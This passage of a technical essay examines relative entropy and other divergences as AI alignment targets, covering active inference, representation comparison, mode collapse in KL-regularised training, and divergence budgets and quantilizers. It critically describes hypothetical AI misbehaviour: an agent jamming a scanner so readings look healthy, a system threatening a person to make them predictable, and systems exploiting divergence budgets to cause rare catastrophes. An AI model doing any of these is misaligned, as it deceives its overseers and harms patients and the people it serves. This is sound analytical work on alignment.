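In the medical example, a hidden draw for each patient, made whichever treatment they get, could determine how they would fare under the old treatment. The enlarged state records both the draw and the actual outcome. Under the old treatment the outcome equals the draw, and under the new one the patient recovers whatever the draw. All the randomness comes from the draw, so the enlarged state has an entropy of 0.358 nats under both treatments. The enlarged target keeps the old probabilities for the actual outcome and makes the draw uniform and independent of it. The relative entropy is then 1.099 nats for copying the current rates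 and 0.846 nats for curing everyone, so the system cures everyone. The gap of 0.252 nats is exactly the gap between their cross-entropies.

The trick is valid, so any agent that maximises expected utility over finitely many states has a relative-entropy description. But it doesn't make the human reference suitable, because the enlarged target requires outcomes unrelated to how patients would have fared under the old treatment, and no human data look like that. If a researcher could somehow observe the draws and took the enlarged target from real patients, who all had the old treatment, outcome and draw would match in every case. Copying would again have a relative entropy of zero, while the cure would have an infinite one, because no patient in the data recovered after drawing death.

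A less artificial version comes from physics. The entropy of a closed system never falls, so an agent that makes one part of the world more orderly must increase disorder elsewhere, for example by releasing waste heat. If the description includes the heat, total entropy may be nearly constant. But then the target must assign probabilities to the microscopic details of the heat, and those probabilities would again come from the designer rather than from people.

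### Choosing the target

A more practical remedy is to sharpen the target by increasing α. With log q as the utility function, disability is 2.3 units worse than recovery and death is 4.5 units worse. An agent that maximises expected utility cures everyone whatever α is, but one that minimises relative entropy reproduces the target as closely as it can, so α determines how many patients become disabled or die. When α is 1, the target is the current rates, and when α is 3, about one patient in a thousand becomes disabled and 1.4 in a million die. The two objectives agree completely only as α goes to infinity, which is how *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* recovers expected utility from its framework.

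Sharpening works here only because the most common outcome happens to be the best one. For a disease that kills 60% of patients, sharpening the recorded rates would produce a target in which nearly everybody dies. The target therefore has to describe outcomes that people want, and somebody has to decide what those are, how bad disability is compared with death, and whether to include the patient's consent, the cost of treatment and the effects on other people. A target that covers only recovery, disability and death gives an agent no incentive to protect anything else. Choosing the target therefore involves the whole difficulty of specifying values.

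It may still be easier to describe a desired world than to score every possible one. *On Goal-Models* suggests thinking of goals as models of how an agent wants the world to be, of the same type as its models of how the world is. An architect might work towards a detailed vision of a great cathedral without being able to give meaningful scores to all the inferior ones. The post describes such goals as local but deep, and utility functions as global but shallow. This seems right about architects, but relative entropy needs a probability for every state the system might bring about, including the inferior cathedrals. By the conversion above, those probabilities carry as much information as a utility function.

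### Active inference

Active inference, a theory of perception and action that grew out of neuroscience and the work of Karl Friston, has used targets of this kind for years. A modeller gives an agent a distribution over the observations it prefers, and the agent favours actions that it predicts will produce such observations. It ranks policies by their expected free energy, which *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) writes as

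expected free energy = ambiguity + risk.

Risk is the relative entropy of the predicted observations to the preferred ones. Ambiguity is the average uncertainty about observations that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state of the world. When ambiguity is low, observations reliably indicate that state, so this term encourages the agent to seek clear evidence. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) studies an environment in which the ambiguity term drives the agent towards places with food, where it can best resolve its uncertainty about the hidden state.

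When ambiguity is zero, only the risk remains. *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (2021) points out that KL control, a branch of control theory that steers a system towards a target distribution, minimises this same quantity. If the entropy of the observations is also zero, only the expected preference remains, and the objective becomes ordinary reward maximisation.

Whether an active inference agent would cure the patients depends on how the modeller describes chance. Suppose each patient has a hidden condition, which treatment affects and the observed outcome reveals perfectly. Ambiguity is then zero. The old treatment, which copies the current rates, scores 0, and curing everyone scores 0.105. The agent prefers low scores, so it keeps the old treatment. Now suppose the modeller treats the outcomes as pure chance that reveals nothing hidden. The old treatment then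 scores 0.358 nats, all from ambiguity and none from risk, while the cure still scores 0.105, so the agent cures everyone. The patients and treatments are the same in both cases, so it would be worrying if a modelling convention decided this in a real hospital.

It also matters whether the preferences concern observations or the states behind them. Suppose the target is that 99% of scans show a healthy patient. A treatment that cures 90% of patients, followed by perfectly accurate scans, has an expected free energy of 0.144 nats. If the agent instead jams the scanner so that it always shows a healthy patient, the ambiguity is zero and the risk is 0.010 nats, so the agent would do better by this measure without treating anybody.

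de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, rejects goals defined by an agent's inputs for a similar reason. Builders care about changes in the environment, and any signal the agent receives is only a proxy that it may try to manipulate. Preferences over states avoid this as long as the agent's model correctly represents jammed scanners. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) shows that if observations depend on states in the same way under both distributions, adding the observations to a comparison of states leaves the relative entropy unchanged. If the states match, therefore, the observations match too, but matching observations can hide very different states.

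### One divergence, many objectives

*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* generalises the idea to the joint distribution of an agent's inputs, actions and internal representations. Its authors, Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, show that many familiar objectives follow from the choice of variables and target:

| Variables | Target | Resulting objective |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data and beliefs about what caused them | A model of how the causes produce the data | Perception: accurate but simple beliefs |
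| Future inputs | Probability proportional to the exponential of reward | High reward and varied inputs |
| Future inputs and actions | Reward, the environment's own dynamics and a default distribution of actions | High reward, with a cost for unusual actions |
| Future inputs and actions | A model that infers actions from their effects | Empowerment: as much influence over the inputs as possible |
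| Future inputs and the unknown parameters of a model | The model, with a prior over its parameters | Curiosity: inputs that reveal the parameters |

The second row repeats the medical example, because an agent rewarded for recoveries also gets credit for varied outcomes. Multiplying the exponential of reward by the agent's own distribution of inputs cancels the entropy and recovers plain expected reward. But the resulting target changes with the agent's behaviour, so it can't be a fixed human reference.

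The authors also compare their framework with active inference by considering an agent that has learned everything there is to learn, although they doubt this would happen in a complex environment. Under active inference, the agent would settle on the single most probable input, while under joint divergence minimisation it would keep sampling the whole preferred distribution. If that distribution matched current disease rates, the first agent would cure everyone and the second would keep the rates as they are.

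The framework is a useful map of objectives, but its generality limits what it can contribute to alignment. The paper acknowledges that any system that has settled down can trivially be described as minimising relative entropy if the target is the system's actual distribution. For example, a machine that reliably poisons its patients minimises its divergence from a target distribution in which patients are poisoned. Knowing that a system minimises some relative entropy is therefore not reassuring.

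The paper expresses the hope that agents with flexible world models will need no task rewards. They would settle into niches where they see inputs in proportion to how well they can learn to understand them. Nothing in this process makes the niche good for people, unless what people want happens to be what the agent can predict.

### What an agent has to know to reach a target

Suppose two illnesses are equally common, and each of two drugs cures one of them and does nothing for the other. The target is that every patient recovers. A doctor who prescribes without examining anybody can do no better than to choose at random and cure half the patients with each illness. The divergence of the target from these results is −log 0.5, which is 0.693 nats, or one bit. A doctor who cures everyone needs at least that much information about each patient to tell which of the two illnesses they have.

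This is an instance of a general result. An agent that reaches its target exactly in every situation can be compared with a blind copy, which takes the same actions in the same overall proportions without looking at the situation. The relative entropy of the agent's actions to the copy's, averaged over situations, is the mutual information between action and situation, or how much one reveals about the other. The environment turns actions into results in the same way for both agents, and passing two distributions through the same process never increases their relative entropy. The relative entropy of the target to the copy's results is therefore at most the mutual information. If it is at least k nats for every blind agent, an agent that reaches the target needs at least k nats of information about the situation. Occasional failures lower this requirement only slightly, and a doctor who cures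 99% of patients still needs 0.637 nats.

A target copied from human results may require much less. If doctors currently choose between the drugs at random, a system can match their results without knowing anything about its patients. But a harmful target can require as much as a beneficial one. To make sure that nobody recovers, an agent must identify each illness so that it can prescribe the wrong drug, which also takes 0.693 nats.

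Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, study agents that maximise a reward in an environment with n states and m actions. An observer who initially considers all possible dynamics equally likely gains n log m of information about the environment by seeing which deterministic policy is optimal. This is because relabelling the actions in any state doesn't change the observer's starting beliefs, so all m^n policies are equally likely to be optimal. With ten states and four actions, the observer gains 13.9 nats, or 20 bits. The result holds for any reward that isn't constant, so an agent's competence is good evidence that it knows its environment but very weak evidence about what it is trying to achieve.

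### Two minds without a common list of states

Relative entropy can't be computed directly between a system's internal states and a person's, because two minds have no common list of states. This rules out direct comparison as a fallback when neither results nor competence reveals enough about the system's goals.

The problem appears even with two copies of the same network. Suppose a network has two independent units, one active 90% of the time and the other 10%, and somebody swaps the numbering of the units in the second copy. The copies still compute the same thing, but comparing unit 1 with unit 1 and unit 2 with unit 2 gives a relative entropy of 3.52 nats. Renumbering the units fixes this, but no renumbering will match a network's units to a person's neurons.

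Comparing internal states requires a map from the states of one mind to those of the other, and the choice of map can determine the result. If any map were allowed, one could send every machine state to a human state drawn at random with human frequencies. The relative entropy would then be zero for any machine, so a useful map has to preserve some structure.

de Blanc proposed one way to find such a map, for an agent that replaces its model of the world with a better one and has to work out what its old goal means in the new model. An agent schooled in classical physics might have a goal about the motion of atoms, for example, and then adopt a quantum theory in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. De Blanc looks for a pair of maps, from new states to old ones and back, that let each model simulate the other. The procedure translates a state into the other model, applies an action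 there, translates the result back and compares it with the original model's prediction. The best maps minimise the sum of the relative entropies over all states and actions, plus similar terms for what the agent would see.

In a small test, an agent whose goal was to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor believed the corridor had four positions, then learned that it had five. The best map from ten searches matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the middle position about equally between the two old middle positions. The translated goal was to stand at the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

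De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. The method also assumes that both models have the same sensors and the same possible actions. That is reasonable when one agent revises its own model, but a person and a language model share neither sensors nor possible actions.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a translation is guaranteed to exist. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different latent variables, the unobserved quantities in a model. One agent's latent variable is guaranteed to be a function of the other's if any single observation determines it and the observations are independent of one another once it is known. For example, any large chunk of a gas in equilibrium reveals the gas's temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk reveal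 nothing about a distant one.

Under Wentworth and Lorell's assumptions, no other variables come with this guarantee. The other agent might have a model whose latent variable is simply the first observation. A translation must work even then, so the first observation has to determine the variable, and by the same argument so does the second. They also prove a version for conditions that hold only approximately, using relative entropy to measure the error.

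The theorem gives some reason to expect that an AI system that predicts the world as people do will have the information needed to reconstruct some human concepts. It is less clear that the concepts people most want an AI system to share, such as consent or fairness, meet its conditions, since a single moment of a conversation is rarely enough to determine whether somebody has consented.

### Comparing representations through shared examples

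Researchers who study representational alignment mostly avoid needing a common list of states. They show two systems the same items and compare the relations between items within each system. If a person considers a dog more like a cat than like a lorry, and a network's internal state for the dog is also closer to its state for the cat than to its state for the lorry, the two agree about these items, whatever the states themselves are like. Representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced to neuroscience in 2008, computes the dissimilarity of every pair of items in each system and then correlates the two sets of dissimilarities.

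*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2023) compared image networks with people. Participants picked the odd one out of three pictures of objects, and the researchers inferred each network's choice from the distances between its representations of the pictures. A network's size and architecture had almost no effect on how often it agreed with people, while its training data and objective mattered much more. The networks represented some human concepts well, including food and animals, but not others, such as royal or sports-related objects.

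The researchers then learned a linear transformation of the networks' representations from human choices, which also improved agreement on other sets of human judgements. They fitted it by maximum likelihood, which amounts to minimising a forward divergence. Relative entropy is well defined again because the human and network distributions cover the same three possible choices of odd one out, but it now compares judgements rather than internal states.

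*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compares networks by finding each item's nearest neighbours in one network's representation and checking how many are also nearest neighbours in another's. Vision models that did well on more tasks tended to be more alike. Better language models were also more like vision models when the language models received captions and the vision models received the matching pictures. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that modern networks largely converge on common representations. The trend is striking, but agreement between language and vision models reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement, so the evidence for a shared set of concepts is weaker than "converge" suggests.

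None of these measures detects a difference in goals. Suppose a network scores medical treatments, and an engineer reverses the sign of its final score. One version now recommends the best treatment and the other the worst, but every layer before the last is unchanged, so any comparison of those layers shows perfect agreement.

### Syntropy

Spizzirri (2025), in *Exploring Syntropic Frameworks in AI Alignment*, proposes making agreement between minds part of an AI system's purpose. Spizzirri argues that nobody can write down human values completely and for all time, so developers should design a process from which values can emerge. The central quantity is syntropy, the progressive reduction of agents' uncertainty about each other as they align their internal states. An aligned system would prioritize reducing this uncertainty, especially with humans, even when doing so lowers its immediate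 reward.

In practice, each agent would have a network that predicts what the other agents will do. The network's error is the cross-entropy between their actual behaviour and its predictions, and there is syntropy as long as this error keeps falling. Spizzirri contrasts this with mutual information, which measures how strongly two things are related at one time but not how the relationship develops. Helping somebody could emerge as a value because it stabilises the relationship and makes both sides easier to predict.

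Spizzirri plans to test the idea in the video game Minecraft, with infant agents that feel hunger, pain and loneliness and learn from teacher agents. The paper has no experimental results. Spizzirri acknowledges that the agents might develop values that differ from human values, and that an agent might learn to predict people in order to control or exploit them, which Spizzirri calls manipulative syntropy.

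The second danger is built into the measure, because an AI system can reduce the error either by predicting a person better or by making the person's behaviour less varied. Suppose a person helps, declines or sabotages as often as people do in the running example. A system that starts by treating the three responses as equally likely has an error of 1.099 nats, which it can reduce to 0.618 by learning the true probabilities. To go any lower without further information about what the person will do, it has to make the person more predictable. If it threatens the person until they always help, the error falls to zero. The error falls in both stages, so the measure doesn't distinguish learning from coercion.

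Making an AI system predictable to people is more attractive because it helps them notice when something is wrong. But a system can be predictable without being friendly, just as a prisoner may know exactly what an unfriendly guard will do next.

### Sharing beliefs without sharing goals

A more basic objection to any comparison of beliefs or concepts is that two agents can agree about everything and still want different things. Two bidders at an auction may have the same information about a painting and the same idea of what owning it means. The relative entropy between their beliefs could be zero, and each would still want the other to lose. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies to such a pair because its assumptions don't involve preferences.

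*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) treats value as a separate layer from state representations and world models. It defines maps that translate one subject's representation of a state into a form that another's world model can process, while preserving the differences between them. A good translation helps a person and a machine discuss what should happen, but it doesn't make them agree.

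A developer could include goals in the comparison. The conversion between utilities and targets represents each agent's goals as a distribution over states of the world, and if both agents describe those states in the same terms, the relative entropy between their targets is well defined. The developer would first have to extract the goals from the network, which nobody can yet do reliably. The result also depends on α. The medical targets with α equal to 1 and 3 come from the same utilities, and agents that maximised expected utility would cure everyone under either, but the relative entropy of the first target to the second is 0.4 nats.

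Even identical goals might not be enough if they refer to the person who has them. Someone who wants to run a company doesn't want an AI system that copies this goal and wants to run the company itself.

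## Does the direction or type of divergence change the result?

Whether a developer compares actions, states of the world or goals, relative entropy is only one way to measure the gap. Many of the alternatives belong to a family called f-divergences. If P is the human reference and Q is the system's distribution, an f-divergence has the form

the sum over all outcomes x of Q(x) f(P(x)/Q(x)),

where f is a convex function (its graph curves upwards) that is zero when the ratio is 1. Setting f(t) = t log t gives the forward divergence, and f(t) = −log t gives the reverse. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, another member of the family, is the average relative entropy of the two distributions to a 50:50 mixture of them. It is symmetric and never exceeds 0.693 nats. For the human reference and AI system in the running example it is 0.033 nats, although the forward divergence there is infinite.

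All these measures are zero when the system matches the reference exactly and positive otherwise. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) point out in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* that the measures therefore share the same optimum whenever the system can match the reference. Close to the reference, training also follows nearly the same path under each measure. For example, if people help with probability 0.7 and a system helps with probability 0.72, the forward divergence is 0.00098 nats and the reverse is 0.00097. The choice of measure matters only if the system cannot match the reference, or if training stops while the two are still far apart.

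### Two peaks and one bell curve

Suppose a branch has fallen in the middle of a road. Half the drivers pass it on the left and half on the right, about 2 metres from its centre, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. About one driver in 740 comes within half a metre of the centre and hits the branch. An engineer wants to copy these drivers with a model that can only produce a single bell curve of positions.

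| Best fit under | Centre of the curve | Standard deviation | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence | Hits the branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward divergence | On the branch | 2.06 m | 0.72 | 2.10 | 19% |
| Reverse divergence | 2 m to one side | 0.5 m | 15.3 | 0.69 | 0.1% |

The forward divergence averages over what drivers do, so it is very high for a model that almost never takes the side half of them take. The best single curve therefore covers both sides, with its peak on the branch. The reverse divergence averages over what the model does, so a model that always passes on the left has a reverse divergence of only log 2, or 0.69 nats, even though half of the drivers pass on the right.

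The reverse divergence is better for avoiding branches. It also helps the robot in the earlier example that strips an engine it cannot rebuild. If the owner calls a mechanic one time in ten and the robot always does, the robot's reverse divergence is 2.3 nats. A botched rebuild would have a higher divergence because it would involve many actions that the owner almost never takes.

Neither direction is satisfactory for a system meant to reflect people's views. Suppose half the public strongly supports a law and half strongly opposes it. A one-peaked model fitted with the forward divergence would mostly produce lukewarm answers that hardly anybody agrees with. The same model fitted with the reverse divergence would sound like a real supporter or a real opponent, and would leave out the views of the other half. This one-sidedness is also harder to notice than the lukewarm answers, because each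 answer on its own looks like something a person would say.

In practice, developers who train on human records have little choice of direction. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025) shows that the forward divergence is the only f-divergence that ordinary gradient training can minimise from samples alone. Human text provides those samples. The reverse divergence requires knowing how likely a person would have been to write a given machine-generated sentence. Nobody knows this, so a developer who wants the reverse divergence has to use a model of people instead.

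### Spreading in large networks

A language model can have many peaks, so it is not obvious that the bell curve tells us much about one. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, show that part of the lesson carries over. They prove that when a network with a standard output layer has finished minimising the forward divergence,

entropy of the system = entropy of the reference + remaining forward divergence,

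averaged over the training contexts. The wide curve in the driving example obeys the same rule, since its entropy exceeds the drivers' by 0.72 nats.

The rule also implies that a base model's entropy should equal its training loss. Zucchet and Linderman found that this is surprisingly accurate for the open OLMo 2 models, even though developers usually stop pretraining before it converges. If it held for Chinchilla, the earlier estimate of its forward divergence would mean that the model is about 0.25 nats per token less certain than a perfect predictor of human text. Base models therefore tend to err by giving too much probability to text people would not write, rather than by being overconfident.

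The reverse divergence has no such rule. In a toy language model it usually lowered entropy, but raised it when the reference was too hard to match. Zucchet and Linderman also tested both directions in distillation, which trains a student model to copy a teacher. They taught a small Qwen3 model mathematics from three larger ones, training on answers written by either the student or the teacher. In every case, the forward divergence raised the student's entropy and the reverse lowered it. The source of the answers also affected entropy, but only a third to a half as much as the direction did.

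The reverse divergence sometimes preserves a model's existing behavior better than the forward divergence. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), fitting a new target with the forward divergence can pull probability away from old peaks, while the reverse divergence can move one peak to the target and leave the others alone. Lambert's *Lecture 10* adds that expecting peak-seeking (reverse) training to forget more assumes a policy with only one peak. It also cites an experiment that attributes reinforcement learning's advantage in preserving behavior to training on the model's own outputs, so the direction of the divergence may not be the cause.

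### Fine-tuning with four divergences

Go and colleagues ran an early systematic comparison of divergences. They fine-tuned language models, mostly a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, towards explicit target distributions. They used the forward, reverse and Jensen-Shannon divergences and total variation distance, which measures how much probability two distributions place differently. Each target was a pretrained model's own distribution, reweighted to meet some preference, rather than a human distribution.

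In one of the 13 tasks, the model had to write text with positive sentiment. In others, it had to include a particular word, such as "amazing" or the much rarer "Wikileaks", or mention women more often than men in half of its texts about scientists. The researchers also trained models to write code that compiled and summaries that named only people and places found in the source.

The reverse divergence generally satisfied the preference best but gave the least diverse text, while the forward divergence did the opposite. Jensen-Shannon fell between them, and no other method beat it on both alignment and diversity in any experiment where the researchers plotted the trade-off. The ordering on the sentiment task stayed the same as they scaled the model up to 1.5 billion parameters.

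When the task was to include a word, Go and colleagues found that training on the forward divergence gave worse results than the other methods, even when they measured success by the forward divergence. They suggest that its training signal was too noisy. When they made sure that the model could represent its target, training on the reverse divergence still reduced entropy at first, but entropy then recovered as the model covered the rest of the distribution. This recovery is expected because the divergences share an optimum. Stopping training before it happens can make the loss of diversity permanent.

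Jensen-Shannon has not been a reliable compromise in later work. In *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Na, Na and colleagues (2026) used different divergences as the penalty in reinforcement learning on Gemma-2B, a small Google model. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with the model's answers before reinforcement learning. The Wasserstein distance in the last row is an optimal-transport distance, which accounts for how similar outcomes are.

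| Penalty | Wins on summaries | Wins on dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse divergence | 85% | 83% |
| Forward divergence | 32% | 81% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 54% | 74% |
| Wasserstein distance | 92% | 85% |

Na and colleagues attribute the poor summaries under the forward divergence to unstable training caused by very large probability ratios. The comparisons score only quality, so a model could win all of them while giving everybody nearly the same answer.

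### Is the direction to blame for lost diversity?

Language models often become repetitive after reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. This training moves the model towards a target, which is the reference policy reweighted in favour of high rewards. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a flexible network can match a target with several peaks using either direction of the divergence, so a perfectly trained model has a single peak only if its target does. They conclude that the usual explanation for the repetition, that the penalty is a reverse divergence and so tends to concentrate probability on peaks, is mostly wrong.

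The shape of the target depends on the rewards and the strength of the penalty, β. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy, the higher-reward answer is exp(reward gap/β) times as likely as the other under the target. With a gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which is a common setting, that factor is more than 10^43, so the slightly worse answer has almost no chance of being sampled.

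The penalty can also favour the answer that is likelier under the reference policy. GX-Chen and colleagues consider one answer with a reward of 0.75 and another with a reward of 1, where the first is about 6.7 times likelier under the reference policy. The two are equally likely in the target distribution when β, the strength of the penalty, is about 0.13. A larger β makes the first answer likelier than the second, and a smaller β does the reverse. If the rewards are equal, the odds stay as they were under the reference policy, however weak the penalty.

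Replacing the reverse penalty with a forward one doesn't solve the problem, because the new target can also concentrate on one answer. The training also doesn't amount to minimising a forward divergence to any fixed target.

To test the theory, the researchers trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to output either 1 or 2, with full reward for both. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model settled on a single number, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. The theory roughly predicts this collapse to 1 if that preference was strong. But a few runs evidently settled on 2, and the target never favours the answer that is less likely under the base model when both are equally rewarded, so the training process must also have affected the result.

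Their remedy is to raise the reward of good but unfamiliar answers until all good answers are equally likely in the target. Many runs then gave 1 and 2 about equally often. This is useful for finding several solutions to a problem, but it moves the target further from a human reference, since people don't choose equally among all good answers.

The same arithmetic affects how a model represents public opinion. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider raters who prefer one answer to another by 80% to 20%. With β at 0.1 and a neutral reference policy, training raises the 4-to-1 odds to the tenth power, so the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. They attribute this to the KL penalty, which uses a single number to control both closeness to the reference and entropy. They split the penalty into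 two terms with separate weights. With an entropy weight of 1, the model gives each answer in proportion to its support, adjusted for the reference policy. In practice, they got the best results between this setting and the standard one, and they suggest this is partly because some disagreement among raters is noise.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to reward maximisation itself, which the penalty only counteracts. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a weak penalty gives the reward more influence, and different authors blame different parts of the same formula.

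Newer experiments on direction have given conflicting results. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), models trained with a reverse penalty solved problems in a single style, while those trained with a forward penalty used several and were more likely to find a right answer within a fixed number of attempts. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that a reverse penalty worked better for mathematics, probably because the forward one kept entropy higher than was useful. Zucchet and Linderman found that entropy collapsed under the reverse divergence when a model's teacher was a copy of itself that had seen extra feedback, because each loss of diversity carried over to the next teacher.

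*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) provides the best evidence that direction is not decisive. They measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, for 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by only two other models removed 62% of the base model's diversity. This stage minimises a forward divergence, which is supposed to spread the model's probability across the whole target, but the target was itself narrow. Later reinforcement learning in the same line of models had no KL penalty, and diversity rose slightly. On a set of questions about contested values, the finished model had lost 78% of its diversity.

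The direction of the divergence matters in practice because training is never perfect, but it cannot make up for a narrow target. A developer who wants a model to reflect a range of people should first check whether the target contains that range.

### Outcomes as unordered labels

Every f-divergence ignores how similar outcomes are to one another. Suppose a pharmacist answers a question about a dose with "take one tablet" 98% of the time, and with "take a single tablet" and "take ten tablets" 1% of the time each. One AI system says "one" 50% of the time, "a single" 49% and "ten" 1%. Another says "one" 50% of the time, "a single" 1% and "ten" 49%. Both have a forward KL divergence of 0.62 nats from the pharmacist and a reverse KL divergence of 1.57 nats. Their Jensen-Shannon divergences are also equal, although the first system has only changed its wording and the second recommends a poisonous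 dose 49% of the time.

Optimal-transport distances can distinguish the harmless system from the dangerous one. If each distribution is a pile of earth spread over the possible outcomes, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. If "one" and "a single" are 0.1 apart, and "ten" is 10 away from both, the harmless system is 0.048 from the pharmacist and the dangerous one is 4.8. The distance also stays finite when an outcome is impossible under one distribution. This makes training more stable, but it removes the infinite penalty for doing something the reference never does.

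*EMO* (Ren, Wu and Zhu, 2023) used this idea to fine-tune language models. Cross-entropy training treats every token except the one the human wrote as equally wrong, whereas EMO treats "glad" as close to "happy" and "cat" as far from "galaxy". The exact distance between the model's distribution and the human one took too much computation, so Ren and colleagues minimised an upper limit on it, alongside the usual cross-entropy. This brought the models' text closer to human text on a standard measure. But when several next tokens are possible, the simple version of that limit is lowest if the model puts all its probability on the token that is closest, on average, to the possible ones. A measure that accounts for similarity can therefore still destroy diversity, a flaw that Ren and colleagues acknowledge and offer a correction for.

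The Wasserstein penalty that Na and colleagues tested works on the same principle. It beat the reverse divergence in about 61% of direct comparisons on summaries and 62% on dialogue, but only 53% on summaries from a larger model. Changing the formula for the distance between tokens raised the result on summaries from 61% to 64%, so the method doesn't seem very sensitive to that choice, at least when GPT-4 picks the better summary.

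Both groups derived the penalty for substituting one token for another from a trained model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. Tokens that can follow the same words tend to have similar embeddings. This works for "glad" and "happy", but "increase" and "decrease" can also follow the same words, and confusing them in a prescription could kill somebody. For an alignment target, the penalty should reflect how much a substitution matters to people, and no text statistic is guaranteed to measure that.

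Someone therefore has to decide how far apart outcomes are, for example whether a polite lie is closer to tact or to fraud. People who disagree about assisted dying disagree partly about whether it is closer to palliative care or to killing, and whoever chooses the cost function has to take a side. Relative entropy doesn't avoid this judgement, because it treats any two outcomes with different labels as wholly different and any two with the same label as identical.

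## Does a small divergence rule out catastrophic behaviour?

A small reverse divergence from people limits how often a system can do things that people almost never do. But this limit is weaker than it sounds, and the forward divergence, which imitation training reduces, gives an even weaker one. Developers also have to compare the system with a model of people rather than people themselves, which weakens the limit further.

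### How much a budget allows

Suppose people would cause some catastrophe with probability ε over a certain period, and a system's reverse divergence from them over that period is at most D nats. Let p be the probability that the system causes the catastrophe. To find the largest possible p, sort all possible histories into two groups, those with the catastrophe and those without. Merging outcomes never raises relative entropy, so the divergence between the two-way splits is also at most D:

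p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) ≤ D.

A system can reach this limit exactly by making the catastrophe more likely and otherwise behaving as people do, so the divergence alone can't give a better guarantee. The table shows the largest p for several divergence budgets.

| Probability under people | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 2.3 nats | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3.7% | 22% | 43% | 100% |
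| One in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 20% | 76% |
| One in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 13% | 52% |

With a budget of 0.1 nats, a system could cause a one-in-a-million catastrophe 1.2% of the time, about 12,000 times as often as people would. This is because relative entropy takes the logarithm of the increase and weights it by how often the system causes the event. A system that caused the catastrophe 1% of the time would be 10,000 times as likely to cause it as people are, but the natural logarithm of 10,000 is only 9.2, and 1% of that is 0.092 nats. For the same reason, it hardly helps if the event is a thousand times rarer among people.

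If people would never cause the event, ε is zero and any finite budget rules it out. This is the main attraction of the reverse divergence, but records of behaviour can't establish that ε is zero. Even to be 95% confident that ε is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million independent records with no instance of the event.

The budget also has to cover the whole period. Suppose a developer allows 0.01 nats at each of 1,000 independent decisions, and people would cause the catastrophe at one decision in a million. The system can then cause it with probability 0.16% at each decision, which gives a 79% chance of at least one catastrophe over the whole period, compared with 0.1% for people.

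### Weaker measures

The forward divergence doesn't even rule out acts that people never commit. A system could copy people perfectly 99% of the time and do something no human would do the other 1%. Every human action would then have 0.99 times its probability under the human reference, so the forward divergence would be −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. It would be the same whether the other 1% was harmless gibberish or mass murder.

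A forward divergence of D allows a model to take acts that the human reference would never take with probability up to 1 − e^(−D), the same limit as for an imitator departing from a predictable expert. For 10 nats, that is 99.995%. The earlier estimates for Chinchilla, 0.16 to 0.25 nats per token, would allow it to put 15% to 22% of its probability on tokens that nobody would write. The real share is probably much smaller, but the loss alone can't confirm that.

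Total variation distance, the amount of probability that two distributions place differently, is also a weak constraint. A limit of 0.01 allows a system to do anything 1% of the time. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a developer maximises expected reward under such a limit, only reward-optimal actions become more likely, even when the reference is a perfect copy of trustworthy people. If the reward is flawed, these may be exactly the actions the developer wants to avoid.

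### Quantilizers

If a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance under the human reference, guaranteeing that the model's chance is no more than one in 100,000 would require a KL budget of about 0.000014 nats. That leaves almost no room to improve on people. A different kind of limit gives the same protection and leaves much more room for improvement.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It starts from a distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one, and ranks the actions by expected utility. A 0.1-quantilizer then picks at random from the top tenth of the distribution, keeping the relative probabilities of those actions the same. Actions that held a tenth of the original probability now hold all of it, so each action, and any event that depends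 on the action, becomes at most ten times as likely as before.

The quantilizer's reverse KL divergence from people is at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats. If people would cause a catastrophe with probability one in a million, the quantilizer can cause it with probability at most one in 100,000, because it makes no action more than ten times as likely. An agent limited only to a KL divergence of 2.3 nats can cause the same catastrophe 20% of the time. The KL limit applies to the average logarithm of the increase in probability, so the agent can keep ordinary actions about as likely as they are for people and still make a terrible one far more likely.

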